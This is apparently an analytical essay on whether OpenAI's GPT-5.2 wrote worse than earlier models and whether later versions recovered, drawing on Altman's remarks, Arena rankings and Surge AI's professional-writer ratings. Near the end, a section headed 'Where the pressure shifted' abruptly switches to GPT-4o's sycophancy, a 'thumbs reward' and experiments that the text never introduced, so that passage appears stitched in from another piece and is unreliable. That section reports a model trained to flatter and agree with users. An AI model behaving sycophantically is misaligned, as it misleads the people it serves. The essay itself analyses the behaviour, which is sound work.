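OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. At a developer town hall the next month, Sam Altman responded to complaints that its writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. "I think we just screwed that up," he said, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He explained that OpenAI had limited bandwidth and had decided to put most of its effort into intelligence, reasoning, coding and engineering, adding that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". He hoped later models in the series would write much better than GPT-4.5.

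A program cannot score some of the goals that OpenAI favored. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) stressed spreadsheets, presentations, code and the use of tools. One of its main results was that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 70.9% of tasks in GDPval, a test in which judges compare a model's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. Slide decks have no answer key, and neither do short stories, so OpenAI's priorities are better described as work that businesses pay for than as work that is easy to check.

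OpenAI may also have been in a hurry. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* notes that GPT-5.2 came out only weeks after Altman reportedly declared a "code red" over a rival Google model. Lack of time could explain why writing got less attention, and Altman didn't say the reason was that writing is hard to measure.

### Did the writing get worse?

There were many individual complaints, but they aren't enough to answer this. Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, cites a blogger who found a flatter tone and worse translation. Votes from many users are better evidence. Arena (2026), a website where visitors vote on models' answers, ranked 425 models for creative writing in November 2026.

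| Model | Released | Rank in creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 71 |
| GPT-5 (High) | August 2025 | 163 |
| GPT-5.1 (High) | Weeks before GPT-5.2 | 83 |
| GPT-5.2 (High) | December 2025 | 145 |

"High" refers to how much the model reasons before it answers. GPT-5.2 ranks far below GPT-4.5, as Altman's critics said, and also below GPT-5.1. But it ranks above GPT-5, so whether its writing declined depends on which earlier model it is compared with. Ranks also exaggerate small differences when many models have similar scores.

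A steady loss of writing ability, as OpenAI trained its models increasingly on checkable tasks, doesn't easily explain this movement up and down. If it did, GPT-5.1 should have been worse than GPT-5, unless OpenAI did something else to improve its writing. GPT-4.5 was also an unusually strong baseline. It still shared first place in the overall text vote in October 2025, months after its release, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, an earlier ranking from the same website.

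The data company Surge AI had screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and other experienced writers make more than 5,000 comparisons between pairs of responses, without knowing which models had produced them. Surge AI concluded from their explanations that GPT-5.2 was excellent at emails and marketing copy but struggled with more creative tasks. Marketing copy needs someone to judge its quality as much as fiction does, so that need can't explain why GPT-5.2 did better at marketing copy. The difference fits OpenAI's emphasis on professional work.

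OpenAI might not have noticed the decline by using an automated judge. GPT-5.2 came third on EQ-Bench, which uses a language model as its grader, according to *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*. When Surge AI compared the grader for EQ-Bench's creative writing test with expert writers, the two agreed as little as 43% of the time. Choosing between two responses at random would match the experts about half the time. In one case the grader preferred a story with four metaphors in its first five sentences, which a human judge called "excessive to the point of parody". Surge AI sells human-made data and so has a commercial interest in such findings, but it publishes the stories, so readers can judge them.

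### Did it recover?

In March 2026, OpenAI described GPT-5.3 Instant as a stronger writing partner. It supported this with two poems about a Philadelphia mailman's last day at work, one from the new model and one from GPT-5.2 Instant. A single example chosen by the company can't show how much the model has improved in general.

Professional writers' ratings in Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* are the best independent evidence of a recovery. The table gives the scores as of August 2026.

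| Model | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 955 | 930–980 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 991 | 975–1007 |
| GPT-5.4 | 980 | 964–997 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1038 | 1020–1055 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1061 | 1040–1082 |

GPT-5.4 was not clearly better than GPT-5.2 and scored slightly below the chat version. GPT-5.5 was the first clear improvement, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 106 points higher than GPT-5.2. If the scores work like chess ratings, writers would prefer GPT-5.6 Sol's response to GPT-5.2's about 65% of the time.

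The delay fits Altman's explanation, because OpenAI was still concentrating on office work when it released GPT-5.4, and that model's writing score hardly moved. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* describes a "particular focus" on spreadsheets, presentations and documents, and the average score on an internal test of spreadsheet work rose from 68.4% with GPT-5.2 to 87.3% with GPT-5.4. But *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* describes GPT-5.5 as also a model for coding, computer use and knowledge work, and the model led a difficult coding test with 82.7%. Its writing still improved, so coding can improve without writing getting worse.

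It is less certain whether OpenAI has overtaken GPT-4.5, as Altman hoped, because Surge AI did not test that model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 allows an indirect comparison. The professional writers gave it 1015 points, clearly fewer than they gave GPT-5.6 Sol, while Arena's voters ranked it 33rd in creative writing, well ahead of GPT-4.5 at 71st. If the writers and the voters had the same taste, GPT-5.6 Sol would probably beat GPT-4.5. Surge AI argues that their tastes differ, because visitors to sites like Arena often spend only seconds on a comparison and reward a strong first impression.

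OpenAI's models still lag somewhat behind competitors in writing. Claude Fable 5 led the professional writers' ratings with 1118 points, and no OpenAI model ranked in Arena's top 15 for creative writing in November 2026.

### Where the pressure shifted

For GPT-4o, the best-documented cause is OpenAI's decision to release the model. OpenAI said it went ahead despite a warning from its own testers, and it had little reason to invent a story that makes it look careless. The decision explains why the sycophantic model reached the public, but not why training produced it.

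The choice of rewards probably caused the sycophancy itself. OpenAI added a reward that can favor agreement, and the model became more agreeable. Memory and the other changes could also have caused it, so this conclusion is only as reliable as OpenAI's early assessment.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the optimizer made the sycophancy worse. If the thumbs reward had a larger spread than the primary signal, it could have had more influence than its assigned weight implied, as in the experiments with rewards on different scales. OpenAI could find out by training the April update again twice, once without the thumbs reward and once with it but with each signal normalized separately. If only the first run stopped the sycophancy, the choice of reward would be the cause. If both did, the way the optimizer combined the rewards would also have contributed.

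Altman's statement suggests that GPT-5.2's writing got worse because of how OpenAI allocated its effort. The statement deserves some trust, since chief executives seldom volunteer that a new product is worse at something. But the explanation also suits OpenAI, because it implies that the company knew how to make the model write well and was just focused on other things. "Effort" and "bandwidth" could mean staff time, computing power or the number of writing prompts in training. If OpenAI gave writing fewer prompts or less weight in training, its choice of rewards and training data was also involved.

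There is no direct evidence that optimizing GPT-5.2 for coding made its prose worse. Such an effect is plausible, because the experiments that combined a checker with a judge show that creative writing can improve or decline in this kind of training. Testing for it would require a comparison run without the coding training.
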